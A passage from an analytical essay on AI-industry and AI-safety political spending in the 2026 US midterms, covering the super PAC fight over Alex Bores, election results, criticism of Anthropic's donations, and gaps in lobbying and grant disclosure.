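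The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry's network had therefore punished one author of a safety law without electing an opponent of such laws. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower total for the race, $21.3 million of the $50.7 million that the networks spent on primaries.

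Brockman is the president of a big AI company, and he helped pay for Leading the Future's campaign against the RAISE Act's author. That would be strange if the group's donors believed that the Act protected big AI companies. Andreessen and Horowitz have a different interest, because their firm invests in many smaller AI companies as well as large ones. They could sincerely believe that the rules would hurt start-ups, even though the thresholds exempt nearly all of them for now.

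By Gage's count, the industry's network lost all three competitive general-election races it entered in November. Public First's Democrats mostly won, including Wiener, who is now going to Congress, and its Republicans mostly lost. That is also what one would expect from a Democratic landslide if the money had made no difference. Gage gives the same warning about the populist groups, because all 11 of their targets lost but most were Republicans.

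In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) describes the election as a turning point for legislation, though AI did not decide most people's votes. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's committees less and to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027. The bill would still need Trump's signature.

In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), the Campaign Legal Center, which works to reduce the influence of money in politics, rejects the division into two sides. It counts Anthropic as part of the industry and estimates that AI companies and their leading figures had given over $180 million to political groups before the election. On this view, Anthropic and its rivals are competing to decide how the government regulates them, and ordinary voters have little say whoever wins. This is a stronger objection to Anthropic's gifts than the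 claim that they secretly help OpenAI, because a company can support a good rule and still have too much influence over how legislators write it.

### Proposals that never reached a legislature

Votes, letters and amendments show what happened to proposed measures, but they reveal little about ideas that advocates dropped because a donor disliked them or a company would never agree. A network could serve AI companies well by supporting modest rules that the companies dislike while keeping more drastic ones off the agenda.

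Limits on the size of new models are an obvious example, as are laws that would make developers pay for any catastrophe they caused, even if they had not been careless. Hashim thinks Congress might now consider such strict liability, which suggests it was not a serious prospect before the election. The movement's funders may have neglected these ideas to protect the companies, because they thought the ideas had no chance of becoming law, or because they thought them bad policy. The absence of such laws is consistent with all three explanations.

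The Center for AI Policy, which wanted compulsory permits, ran out of money in 2025, and its director criticised AI safety grantmakers for passing over groups like his. Coefficient Giving publishes the grants it makes but not a full list of the applications it rejects, so outsiders can't check whether it turns down groups that want strict limits more often than equally capable groups that want mild ones.

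Lobbying reports have a similar weakness. A company lists the bills it lobbied on and its total spending, but it need not disclose whether it wanted a bill to pass. It can also pay a trade association to oppose a measure while its own executives speak in favor of regulation. Researchers could learn more from the comments and draft amendments that companies send to legislators' offices. California's public records laws make some of these available, but the federal equivalent does not cover Congress, so Anthropic's bill became public only because someone leaked it.
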